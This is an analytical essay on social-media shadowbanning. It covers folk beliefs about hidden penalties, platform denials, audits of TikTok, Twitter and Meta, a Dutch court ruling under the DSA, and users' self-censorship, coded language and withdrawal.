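Suppose a platform mistakenly removes a few posts, some of which contain a certain word. Usually only the people who were penalized have anything to report, and others retell their complaints. If ten people describe the same removal in their own words, a reader may count ten cases. The belief that the word triggers removal can therefore keep gaining apparent support even if the platform never removes another post containing it.

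The advice also takes little effort to follow. If replacing the word takes a minute and losing the account would mean losing 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work, replacing it is worthwhile when the chance that this saves the account is better than 1 in 6,000. A user can therefore think the advice is almost certainly wrong and still sensibly follow it. The same reasoning favors passing it on, since following it takes a friend only a minute and might save their account. People who receive the advice can't tell that the sender doubted it.

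Advice that requires a larger sacrifice is tested more strictly. Melanie, one of Bishop's interviewees, began her YouTube career with beauty videos because she had heard that they would do well, although she had other passions. She conceded a lot to a rumor, but she could see how many people watched the videos. Another vlogger, Astrid, mostly talked about books, but got about five times her usual views when she occasionally made the kind of video popular in the beauty community. Someone who avoids a word for fear of a penalty gets no such feedback.

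A denial from the platform does little to correct the belief. Suppose a user thinks that a company secretly suppressing a topic would deny it 95 percent of the time, and that an innocent company would always deny it. If she had put the chance of suppression at 50 percent, the denial should lower her estimate only to about 49 percent. She can reason this way without being paranoid, because she expects a guilty company to deny it almost as often as an innocent one. To change her mind, the company would have to release something that a guilty company could not easily produce, such as removal figures that outsiders could check.

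### What blanket denials do

In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2021) argues that denials can also make users doubt what they know. Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied posts, blogs and videos about shadowbanning. An influencer may notice that certain posts keep losing reach, but Instagram has the code and the data, so people assume it knows better. When Instagram says that shadowbanning doesn't exist, influencers lose confidence in their own observations, and outsiders find it easier to dismiss their criticism. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting". According to Are, Instagram often suggested that users were blaming it for their own boring posts.

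This can be true even if users discount denials. A user may still believe in a shadowban and say so to friends, but hesitate to assert it to a journalist, who may give the company's statement more weight. Bishop's vloggers often introduced their theories with phrases like "I feel like". That might reflect the self-doubt that Cotter describes, or they may have sensibly recognized that they couldn't verify their claims. Seventeen interviews can't show how common either reaction is.

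One reply to Cotter is that platforms and users often mean different things by "shadowban". In the original sense, a shadowban hides a person's posts from everyone else. Many users now apply the word to any unexplained loss of reach, and *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that TikTok users often refer to the recommendation and moderation systems together as "the algorithm". Instagram could deny shadowbanning in the original sense while excluding some posts from recommendations. Since 2023, Instagram has told users on its Account Status page whether their posts can be recommended. According to Are, "non-recommendable" is a new name for "shadowbanned".

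A denial can be literally true, but that doesn't excuse a company that knows what its users are asking and answers a narrower question. Platforms have a motive to do this because, as Gillespie argues, they benefit from letting their removal policies overshadow their methods of reducing reach. A company that had misunderstood the question could clear up the confusion by describing what it demotes.

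The later study *Platform gaslighting* extends the charge to other statements about moderation by TikTok and Instagram's owner, Meta, including some that contradicted users' experience and evidence. A contradiction alone doesn't show who was right. In the University of Michigan article, Mayworm advises platforms to validate users' experiences, which goes a little too far for the same reason. A platform can admit that it demotes some posts without agreeing that it demoted a particular user's.

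### TikTok in January 2026

In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, finalized a deal that gave American investors a stake. Within about a week, users feared that the app was censoring messages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Koya (2026) reports in *TikTok genera temores de censura en EE. UU*.

A similar suspicion arose after a violent immigration crackdown in Minneapolis left two American citizens dead. TikTok users reported that they could not upload videos criticizing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On Sunday 25 January the law professor Stephen Vladeck wrote on Bluesky that he had recorded a TikTok video disputing the government's claimed power to enter homes without judicial warrants in immigration cases. Nine hours later, the video was still "under review" and he could not share it. By 29 January, *Social media as state media* (Legum, Crosby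 and Sims, 2026) had cited his experience under a subheading that described Silicon Valley as helping the White House suppress dissent.

Vladeck had good evidence of a delay, but the words "under review" could have come from a political filter, a backlog of ordinary checks or a broken upload system. *TikTok isn't censoring anyone*, from the newsletter Future Social, argues that a technical failure is the most likely explanation, and that people found it insufficient because they already distrusted platforms and assumed bias. The headline overstates the argument, since a likely technical failure does not rule out censorship.

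Future Social also concedes that platforms have suppressed political content before, and mentions that TikTok had acknowledged technical problems that temporarily suppressed Black Lives Matter posts. That precedent shows that a fault can affect political content, but users who remember it may also take "technical problem" as a familiar excuse.

The change of owners, the deaths in Minneapolis and the stalled videos came within days of each other, so people had someone to suspect, a motive and what looked like censorship. They had no comparable record of failed uploads on harmless subjects, because few people would have told others about a stalled cooking video. Comparing the failure rates of political and non-political videos uploaded during the same hours would help show whether political videos were singled out, and TikTok is best placed to do this.

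### Who gets to hear the lore

Access to other people's knowledge is unequal. Melanie belonged to a Facebook group for established, mostly full-time YouTubers. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit organization for video makers, sent its members a log of suspected platform changes, but membership cost between $75 and $500 a year. Lucy, a lifestyle vlogger, had not joined because she had no money when the guild started. She told Bishop, "I don't know anything about algorithm changes if they happen". *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers by selling theories of visibility to creators. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* (Gallagher and Pecoraro Hernandez, 2025) examines 144 posts about YouTube's algorithm on Reddit's r/NewTubers. Beginners can use free forums like this one, but there they learn largely from other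 beginners.

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when people learn a scoring rule only from others like themselves. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by multiplying each of their features by a secret weight and adding up the results. Applicants see the features and scores of earlier applicants from their own group. If nobody in the group owns a home, they can't learn how much home ownership counts. In the model, they cautiously treat it as worth nothing. Mathematically, a group estimates the bank's weights **w** as Π**w**, the projection of **w** onto the space spanned by its members' features. Applicants then change the features that seem to matter, as far as the expected gain in score justifies the effort.

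An example adapted from the paper shows how having less information limits a group's improvement. An applicant's true creditworthiness depends on savings (weight 2/3), job training (2/3) and paying bills on time (1/3), and the bank uses the same weights. All changes take equal effort. A group that has learned about savings and bills improves its creditworthiness by (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. A group that has learned only about bills improves by (1/3)² = 1/9, a fifth as much. Even if the bank chose the weights that maximize the two groups' total improvement, the first group would improve three times as much as the second.

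In this model, a lack of information can make a group worse off when the groups also differ in how hard it is for them to change, but not by itself. In one of the paper's examples, creditworthiness depends only on a second feature, but the bank's rule that produces the most improvement across both groups puts a negative weight on the first. The disadvantaged group can see only the first feature, so its members reduce it. For them the two features tend to move together, so the second falls as well, and they end up less creditworthy than before.

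Bechavod and colleagues also ran the model on two real datasets, one of Taiwanese credit card clients and one of American adults. They divided people by characteristics such as age, education and country, assuming that people mostly learn from others like themselves. When change was equally hard for every group, all of them improved, but often by very different amounts. The largest gap, in the American data, was between people from Western countries and everyone else. These results come from simulations using data about real people, and nobody observed what those people told each other or how they responded.

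The model also assumes that everyone sees their peers' true scores and draws the right conclusions from them. A poorly informed group in the model does too little, but a real one may also put effort into following wrong advice. Having more contacts helps only if the information they pass on is reasonably accurate. By not joining the guild, Lucy may have missed news of real changes to YouTube's algorithm, but she also avoided any false alarms in the guild's log.

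## How often folk models are right

Suppose a TikTok user says that the app is hiding her posts because she criticized immigration raids, that it does this to critics more than to supporters, and that its owners want critics silenced. She is making four claims: that a penalty occurred, that a particular act triggered it, that one group is penalized more often than others, and that the operator intends this. She could be right about some and wrong about the rest. The pole dancers Instagram apologized to in 2019 were right that it had penalized pole-dancing content, but Instagram said the penalty was a mistake.

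The evidence needed to check a folk model depends on what it claims. Researchers can confirm some penalties by looking at an account from outside, but finding what triggered a penalty usually takes a controlled test or the operator's logs. To establish a disparity between groups, they have to compare many accounts, and they can rarely establish intent without internal documents or testimony.

### Political videos on TikTok in 2026

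Ibrahim and Girmay tested the claim about groups. They chose 67 TikTok accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of the accounts' videos every hour, collecting 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos. They used votes from three language models to determine which videos were on topic, and measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

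Pooling the hourly observations made the gap between the two sides look overwhelming. For Israel and Palestine, the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the sides did not really differ, was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. For Trump, it was too small for the software to represent. Comparing accounts instead, each by the median of its videos' peak reach, showed no statistically significant gap on either topic, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.71. Immigration enforcement showed no significant gap either, but only 21 videos from 11 accounts addressed it, too few to support a conclusion.

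The pooled test failed because it counted repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence, an error called pseudoreplication. Suppose three accounts on one side get 100, 200 and 300 views per 1,000 followers, and three on the other side get 150, 250 and 350. The second side is ahead, but not convincingly. Of the 20 ways to assign three of these six accounts to the first side, 14 produce a gap at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.7.

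Now suppose someone records each account's number every hour for 100 hours, and the numbers barely change. A standard rank test that treats the 600 observations as independent gives a p-value below one in 100 billion, as if 300 separate accounts on each side had shown the same pattern. But there are still only six accounts, and the gap is no larger than before.

TikTok's hourly counts were nearly as repetitive. About 98 percent of the variation in reach was between videos, and 2 percent was between hours for the same video. The 173,050 observations of on-topic videos therefore contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay also shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that no real effect of politics could remain. The pooled test still found a "significant" gap in 95 percent of the shuffles,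 while the account-level test found one in 4 percent, close to the 5 percent expected by chance.

The two sides' accounts also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account. View counts do not rise in proportion to followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. A creator who compares her view counts with a rival's faces the same problems with far less data.

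### What the TikTok audit leaves open

Ibrahim and Girmay claim only to have ruled out moderate to large effects on the accounts they followed. They used Cliff's δ, which pairs every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first side's account has more reach, minus the share in which the second side's does. They estimated δ at 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, but the margins of error extended to about 0.5. At 0.5, one side's account would have more reach in 75 percent of pairs. The audit makes a more lopsided split unlikely, but a split of 65 to 35 would still fit the data.

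They also compared individual videos, adjusting for follower numbers and the age of the video. By their best estimate, pro-Trump videos peaked at about 2.3 times the views of anti-Trump ones, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 6 times. A test better suited to so few accounts gave a p-value of 0.22, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the range also includes gaps that any creator would care about, and the estimated difference is in the direction Trump's critics would suspect.

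The audit cannot show whether TikTok demoted individual posts. The typical account contributed five on-topic videos, and demoting one would barely change the account's median. The comparison also would not detect penalties that affected both sides equally. A creator who says TikTok hid one of her videos may therefore be right, even if her side as a whole was not penalized.

Ibrahim and Girmay did find one clear difference: videos that opposed Trump or supported Palestinians got more likes, shares and saves per view. They suggest that a more engaged audience better explains what looks like a shadowban in their data. The higher engagement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reactions per view would probably also rise if TikTok showed a video mainly to the creator's followers and withheld it from strangers. Ibrahim and Girmay accept that higher engagement does not by itself rule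 out suppression.

Their choice of accounts also limits the result. They used Google searches to look for prominent voices, and a creator whom TikTok had thoroughly suppressed might never have become prominent enough to find.

### Earlier audits of Twitter

Twitter was easier to audit in 2020 because outsiders could test directly for some restrictions instead of interpreting view counts. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan checked more than 2.5 million profiles that April to see whether Twitter left them out of search suggestions or search results, or hid their tweets in conversations. They found restrictions on 2.34 percent of accounts in the networks around randomly chosen users, and on 0.50 percent around members of the French parliament. Their method could miss other kinds of restriction but did not count unrestricted accounts as restricted,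 so these are minimum figures for the accounts they checked.

This confirmed that Twitter imposed hidden penalties, though it had denied shadowbanning in 2018. In that denial, quoted by the technology site ITPro, Twitter used the word only to mean hiding a person's posts from everyone else.

The restricted accounts were also clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, Twitter had restricted 45 percent, which would be practically impossible if every account had the same 2.34 percent chance of being restricted. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore considered a random bug unlikely, but a faulty rule that depended on whom people interact with would produce clusters too.

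*Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts that in 2018 Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the names of prominent Republicans, including Representatives Jim Jordan, Mark Meadows and Matt Gaetz. Many Republicans saw this as political censorship. But the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Twitter's algorithm considered the behavior of other accounts, so it could mistake Republicans for trolls if extremists interacted more with them than with Democrats. If that is what happened, the Republicans were right about the penalty, and perhaps about being hit more often, but wrong about the intent. The clusters found in 2020 are consistent with Benkler's explanation but don't prove it.

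Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021. They found that shadowbans were relatively rare, more common among accounts that behaved like bots, and less common among verified and older accounts. Twitter was more likely to push down replies from accounts that discussed politics, whether they leaned left or right.

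*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), an earlier summary of the project, reports that 6.2 percent of 41,092 accounts had a restriction in at least one of six rounds of testing over a year. Accounts that a piece of software scored as bot-like were more likely to have three of the four kinds of restriction, but less likely to have their replies pushed down. A high score does not prove that an account is automated.

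In *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, Jaidka, Churina and colleagues report that hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. A user who had correctly identified such a trigger in 2020 would have had an outdated model a year later.

Totals also reveal little about how often users are right that they have been shadowbanned. In the CDT survey, nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. That is not very far from 6.2 percent, although the survey covered many platforms and a different period. But suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users believe they have been shadowbanned and 62 actually have been. The believers could include anywhere from none to all of those 62, so between 0 and 62 percent of the believers could be right. Researchers would have to check the same people's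 beliefs and accounts to determine the share.

### Arabic posts on Facebook and Instagram

During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, many Palestinians and their supporters accused Facebook and Instagram of censoring them. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which reported in 2022. BSR examined internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta staff and affected people.

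Meta was confirmed to have imposed hidden penalties. It had wrongly removed posts and counted the removals as strikes against the users who posted them, which could reduce the visibility of their other posts. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find by searching, but not when it placed their posts lower in people's feeds. Users who lost reach and suspected an undisclosed penalty could therefore have been right.

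BSR also confirmed one trigger, the hashtag #AlAqsa. A worker at an outsourcing company had added it to a blocklist after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it widely for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Other losses of reach had different causes. An Instagram fault had affected stories around the world, and Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its message. Someone whose post about Palestine lost reach because it had been reshared repeatedly would have been right that Meta demoted it but wrong to blame the topic.

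On the claim about groups, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it may have sent posts to moderators who did not understand the dialect. BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language. If Arabic speakers posted more material that came close to breaking the rules, that could explain the disparity even if Meta was equally careful with both languages, but the people affected would still have lost posts that broke no rule.

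BSR found only what it called unintentional bias, meaning that neutral policies, or policies adopted to comply with the law, affected some people more than others. For example, Meta imposed especially severe penalties for praising groups on its list of terrorist organizations, and Palestinians were more likely to mention such a group because Hamas governed Gaza. BSR depended on Meta for its data and many of its interviews, so its failure to find intentional bias is some evidence that there was none, but not proof.

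In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) declined to accept any of BSR's findings. But it reported that since November 2024 it had been sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect, and that it expected fewer errors as a result. This fits BSR's explanation fairly well.

In May 2021, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen began collecting posts that Arab users said Facebook had deleted, as they report in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025). They kept 448 and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one against a translated summary of Facebook's standards. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or had been deleted. They found no violation in 59.4 percent of their judgments. For 53 percent of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators found no violation, and for 33 percent, at least seven found one.

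The evidence doesn't quite support Magdy and colleagues' conclusion that Facebook misapplied its standards to most of these posts. About 41 percent of the posts concerned Palestinian resistance groups, such as Hamas, and their figures. In one, a user asked God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the post's ten annotators personally wanted it removed, but Facebook's rule against praising terrorist groups may have covered it. The annotators and Facebook could agree on what a post meant and still disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In such cases, users who expected the post to be allowed had the wrong model of the rule Facebook applied, even if they had a good argument against that rule.

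The people who contributed posts were also volunteers, recruited through one researcher's Facebook account, and 93 percent of them called Facebook "highly biased". The study supports the claim that Facebook removed many posts that Arab readers considered acceptable under its published rules. It cannot show a disparity because it has no matching set of Hebrew posts, and it does not address intent.

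### Limits on reach that TikTok admitted

In *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org in December 2019, Köver and Reuter report on leaked TikTok moderation rules that told moderators to mark videos by disabled people so that only viewers in the same country could see them. If TikTok considered the users especially vulnerable, it kept their videos out of its main recommendation feed after a certain number of views. TikTok applied this limit automatically to 24 "special users", some of whom were simply fat, and many of whom displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as queer. TikTok admitted the policy and called it a well-meant early measure against bullying.

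The leak confirmed that TikTok had deliberately imposed hidden limits on particular groups. TikTok's motive is less clear. The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* describes another internal document, which required moderators to keep videos out of the feed if they showed "ugly facial looks" or a crack in the wall. The document gave keeping new users as the reason and did not mention bullying, but TikTok's spokesperson still gave bullying as the reason. The rules that Köver and Reuter obtained did mention bullying, so TikTok may have had different motives for different rules.

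These limits were triggered by who the users were or where they lived. A user trying to find the hashtag or phrase that had hurt her reach would have been looking for the wrong kind of cause.

A user may also be unaware that the platform is limiting her videos. Annika, one of the 24 users, was a 21-year-old who posted dance videos and described herself as a confident fat woman. She learned about the list from the reporters. Two of her videos had gone viral about a year earlier and she had more than 22,000 followers, so she had no obvious reason to suspect a limit. Most research on shadowbans starts with people who think they have one, so it misses people like Annika. Their folk models are wrong too, because they believe the platform is treating them normally.

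### A shadowban confirmed in court

In October 2023 the Dutch privacy activist Danny Mekić posted a link on X, formerly Twitter, to a news article containing the term "child porn". X's automated system flagged the post and restricted his account. Mekić learned of the restriction only when other users said they could not find his account, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. At first X explained only in general terms how it detects child abuse material. In January 2024 its representative confirmed that this post had prompted the restriction.

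That July, a court in Amsterdam ruled that X had violated the European Union's Digital Services Act by hiding the account from search suggestions without notice (Golunova, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, 2024). Leerssen believes it was the first ruling of its kind (*The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, 2024).

X undoubtedly penalized Mekić, and it said what triggered the penalty. But his post also criticized the European Commission, so an onlooker could easily have concluded that X was punishing political criticism. X's explanation doesn't support that theory, and one case isn't enough to tell whether X restricts critics more than other users.

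### What can be said about overall accuracy

No one can give a meaningful percentage for how often folk models are right, because the known cases are far from a random sample. Leaks and lawsuits tend to surface when an operator has done something, so they overrepresent correct suspicions. The low hit rate on Reddit's r/ShadowBan probably understates how often users are right, since it counts only full shadowbans.

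People are right that platforms secretly reduce some users' reach, and they have been right even when platforms denied it. A user who infers a shadowban from a drop in engagement alone is probably wrong, at least where full shadowbans are as rare as they seem to be on Reddit. Claims that platforms restrict particular groups have a mixed record. They held up for disabled users of TikTok in 2019 and, with some reservations, for Arabic speakers on Meta's platforms, but not for the political accounts on TikTok in April 2026, unless the gap was too small to detect. Claims about intent have the least support. Of the cases here, only TikTok's leaked rules establish that an operator meant to restrict a group, and the motive is disputed.

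Users' beliefs about what triggered a penalty are the hardest to assess, although the trigger is what users most need to know to avoid another penalty. In the two clearest cases, #AlAqsa and Mekić's post, the explanation came from inside the company. Outsiders can find associations, as Jaidka and colleagues did with hashtags, but they can seldom tell whether the platform reacted to a hashtag or to something else about the people who used it.

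Operators could measure accuracy much better by asking a random sample of users whether they had been penalized and why, then comparing the answers with their own records. This would count both false suspicions and penalties that users had missed. Researchers have used comparable records from tax authorities to show that firms overestimate their risk of an audit. None of the platform studies described here compared the beliefs of a random sample of users with the operator's records.

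## Silence, coded language and withdrawal as responses to a feared penalty

Users who fear a penalty rarely know exactly what would trigger it, so they can't avoid only the trigger. Some stop discussing a whole subject, some keep discussing it in coded language, and some leave the platform. Each response can lead them to give up speech or income when no rule required it.

### Chilling and ordinary deterrence

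A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from permitted conduct because they fear a penalty. The idea became prominent through US Supreme Court cases of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1964 the Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true criticism, because they might be unable to prove it in court or afford to try.

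The standard theory of chilling effects comes from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). It distinguishes benign deterrence, as when a libel law stops someone from publishing a lie, as intended, from chilling, as when the law stops someone from publishing the truth. Even people who know their conduct is lawful have to consider that a court might wrongly rule against them.

An automated enforcer may penalize what its published rules allow. It makes sense to say that people are chilled when they hold back something those published rules allow, so the man who gave up posting his surgery photos on Facebook was chilled, even though the penalty he avoided was real. If chilling were judged by the rules as applied, an enforcer that always made the same mistake could never chill anyone.

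Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that Schauer's theory is too narrow because it covers only silence. In Penney's account, people who feel watched or threatened also conform to what seems acceptable to those around them. If abuse is normal in their surroundings, feeling watched or threatened can make them more abusive.

### Do uncertain people err on the side of caution?

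The argument that hidden rules lead people to avoid too much has four premises:

1. People cannot see exactly what the enforcer penalizes.
2. The enforcer sometimes penalizes permitted conduct by mistake.
3. A penalty would cost a person more than giving up one post.
4. People who are unsure err on the side of caution.

If all four conditions hold, people will avoid some conduct that the rule permits. The first two hold on many platforms, and the third holds for most people who earn a living from their accounts. The fourth is more doubtful.

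Penney cites many experiments in which people did not weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes. People often don't know what the law says, and one review found that the deterrent effects of criminal punishment were "modest to negligible". Penney also cites the legal scholar Dru Stevenson, who argued that people who regard penalties as unknowable may become too cautious or too careless. In a 2019 study of nearly 1,300 American adults, Danielle Citron and Penney found that a law against online harassment would have a negligible chilling effect, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*.

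This evidence weakens the fourth premise less than it might seem. Someone tempted to steal has a strong reason to go ahead, whereas a user may readily give up a single post. Creators also hear about account penalties constantly, while few people study criminal statutes. Most people do not want to harass anyone and can tell when they are doing so, so a harassment law leaves them little to be unsure about. In the formal model of *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), whether a person self-censors depends on how closely the authority watches, how much it tolerates and how severely it punishes, so the same person could speak freely on one platform and self-censor on another.

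When a penalty is large relative to the gain from posting, uncertainty about the rule can lead a creator to avoid permitted topics too. Suppose she covers ten topics and knows that the platform penalizes one of them, but not which. A post on each topic earns her $5, a penalty would cost her $100, and she has to plan all ten posts before she sees what happens to any of them. Each post has a one-in-ten chance of losing her $100, an expected loss of $10, so it isn't worth the $5. This is true of every topic, so she avoids all ten, including the nine that are permitted. If she had known the rule, she would have dropped one post and earned $45.

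Now suppose a penalty would cost her only $30. The expected loss per post falls to $3, so she posts on all ten topics, earns $50 and loses $30. She also breaks a rule that she would have followed if she had known it. Uncertainty about the rule can therefore lead someone who depends on her account to stay completely silent, and someone who doesn't to post carelessly.

### Coded language

People use coded language, meaning altered words or spellings such as "unalive" for "kill", to keep discussing a topic while trying to avoid a real or imagined automated filter. The nickname "algospeak" dates from about 2021, but the practice is older. British gay men once used a slang called Polari to talk without outsiders understanding, and Chinese internet users replace the names of political leaders with similar-sounding words. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had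 used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation.

People use coded language for very different purposes. Some use it to support others who have survived sexual violence or thought about suicide, because they fear that a filter won't account for the context. Coded language may let them discuss subjects they would otherwise avoid for fear of a penalty. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook have used it to evade misinformation rules that were meant to apply to them.

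Users can rarely tell whether a platform filters a word, so they disguise both blocked words and those only rumored to be blocked. One creator interviewed for *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked, "Do these tactics work or are they just superstitious?" She used them anyway, but refused to disguise "lesbian", "autism" or "disability", and thought this was probably why her TikTok account would never recover. A TikTok spokeswoman has called such fears misplaced because many popular videos discuss subjects close to sex, but those videos don't show how many others failed to get through.

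Disguising a word also makes it harder to read. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tests seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, disguised to different degrees. As the wording became more heavily disguised, the models detected it less often and interpreted it less accurately. The study didn't test people, but they can misunderstand disguised words too. The actress Julia Fox apologized after leaving what looked like a callous comment on a TikTok post that used "mascara" to mean sexual abuse.

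Anyone who searches for the ordinary word may miss posts that avoid it, and newcomers looking for help are the least likely to know the code. Screen readers may also read substituted symbols literally or garble the word, which makes the posts harder for blind users to follow. If the feared filter does not exist, coded language causes these problems without protecting the person who uses it.

Some coded words survive as jokes or signs of belonging. When users wrote "lesbian" with a dollar sign, text-to-speech software read it as "le dollar bean", and people took up the phrase for fun. Other terms have spread into everyday speech. Researchers can't treat the number of coded words on a platform as a measure of fear, because many people who say "unalive" may be following a habit or fitting in with friends.

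### Creators' self-censorship and hidden labor

Kojah and colleagues interviewed eight creators between late 2022 and 2024, seven of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. All belonged to marginalized groups, used social media to promote a business or brand, and believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. Kojah and colleagues describe three kinds of unpaid work these creators did because of shadowbans. Mental and emotional labor included planning around possible penalties and coping with the worry. Misdirected labor was work done for the algorithm instead of the audience, such as disguising words. In community labor, creators compared notices and view counts, or promoted each other's posts.

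One pole dancer wore leggings in her TikTok videos, although they hindered her movement, and changed a routine to make the camera angle less revealing. She understood TikTok's terms to forbid showing her buttocks, so some of this was ordinary compliance. Another creator didn't post photos he considered excellent from a fetish shoot, because he couldn't tell what Instagram meant by "sexual activity". That could be a chilling effect, but only if Instagram's rule would have allowed the photos.

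A third creator noticed that toning down posts to avoid censorship also made them less eye-catching, so they got fewer likes. Many people take low engagement as a sign of a shadowban, so a creator in this position may respond to the drop in likes by becoming even more cautious. Another creator took breaks of two to four days because this had seemed to shorten earlier bans, although engagement might have recovered in that time anyway.

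The study can't show how common any of this is, or whether the platforms had penalized these creators. But its evidence about their work doesn't depend on whether the penalties were real, because the eight lost the hours either way.

Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, interviewed nine Black women and one Black non-binary person who made TikTok videos in the United States. They chose the ten from 30 applicants, excluding those who had not experienced shadowbanning or had started making videos within the previous six months. Some participants used hashtags such as #BlackTikTok to reach Black viewers. Others avoided them, partly because they feared TikTok would restrict their videos and partly to reach a wider audience. A count of missing hashtags would therefore overstate the effect of this fear.

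A student athlete in the study could find no reason why one of her videos was removed and had "tried to be more careful" since, without knowing what to be careful about. A cosplayer stopped livestreaming on her family-friendly account because viewers kept reporting her for nudity, which got her streams banned. She said she had fully followed the rules and that most of the people reporting her were white women.

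### Leaving

People may withdraw from only one subject or feature, as the cosplayer did with livestreams. They may also keep an activity away from an important account, as some developers did with Gemini after the Google suspension. The creator who wondered whether her tactics were superstitious had almost entirely left TikTok, where she was getting "a perpetual 200 views per video at over 10k followers". Leaving was reasonable whether or not TikTok had penalized her, because her work was reaching few people.

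Leaving is hard for people with an established audience, since their followers may not come with them. Several of the creators Williams and colleagues interviewed stayed because of the people they had met. The student athlete took breaks but always returned to what she called "my little family". However, Williams and colleagues recruited largely through TikTok and email addresses on creators' profiles, so they were unlikely to find anyone who had already left.

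### Posting before and after

Posting records can show whether people actually post less. *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023), the closest test of an automated enforcer, followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices from a copyright bot. On average, the accounts tweeted less afterward, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to fall.

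The theory predicts this silence, but some of the missing tweets might have infringed copyright, so their loss would be ordinary deterrence. People who post more also give the bot more to find, so notices may tend to arrive when an account is unusually busy and its activity would probably have fallen anyway. A comparison with equally busy accounts that received no notice would help show how much of the drop the notices caused.

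Signs of silence are weaker on Reddit. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, nearly all removals with an explanation. They gave users a self-censorship score from 0 to 1, which reaches 0.5 when posting falls by about 84 percent. Users withdrew least after removals by bots. On average, scores were 0.072 higher than after bot removals when an individual moderator acted, and 0.085 higher when the message came from a shared moderator-team account.

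Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally than a human's. But more than half of the bots' messages concerned matters such as an account being too new, which hardly anyone would take personally from a human either. The difference between bots and humans persisted within each broad type of violation, though bots may still have handled the simpler cases.

The scores are also low. A user whose posting didn't change would score about 0.065. The average score was 0.081 after removals for formatting and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. If ordinary monthly changes in posting follow a bell curve with the spread that Zhou and colleagues report, Reddit users in general would average about 0.12. Users therefore did not go unusually silent after routine removals.

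Public correction doesn't seem to silence people on X. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares people's posting in the four weeks before and after other users' corrections appeared on their posts, and finds no detectable change. But a correction doesn't threaten the corrected person's account, so this finding is weak evidence of what people do when they fear a penalty.

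Accounts that misrepresented their location posted less after X began showing where accounts were based, according to *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026). X had suspended only 1.7 percent of the accounts studied, too few to explain the decline. The disclosure deterred owners who had been deceiving their readers, and it may also have had a chilling effect on people who had hidden their location for safety.

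All these studies measure time from a visible event, such as a notice or a new label. A person who suspects a shadowban has received no notice, so researchers have no obvious starting date. Posts on r/ShadowBan could provide one, because they record when a user reported the suspicion and whether it was correct.

### Fear of other users

People also keep quiet because of other users. For *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. People were less likely to express their opinions if they had larger audiences, posted less often or felt less supported. Those who did speak often adjusted their views to fit the group, much as Penney's account would predict.

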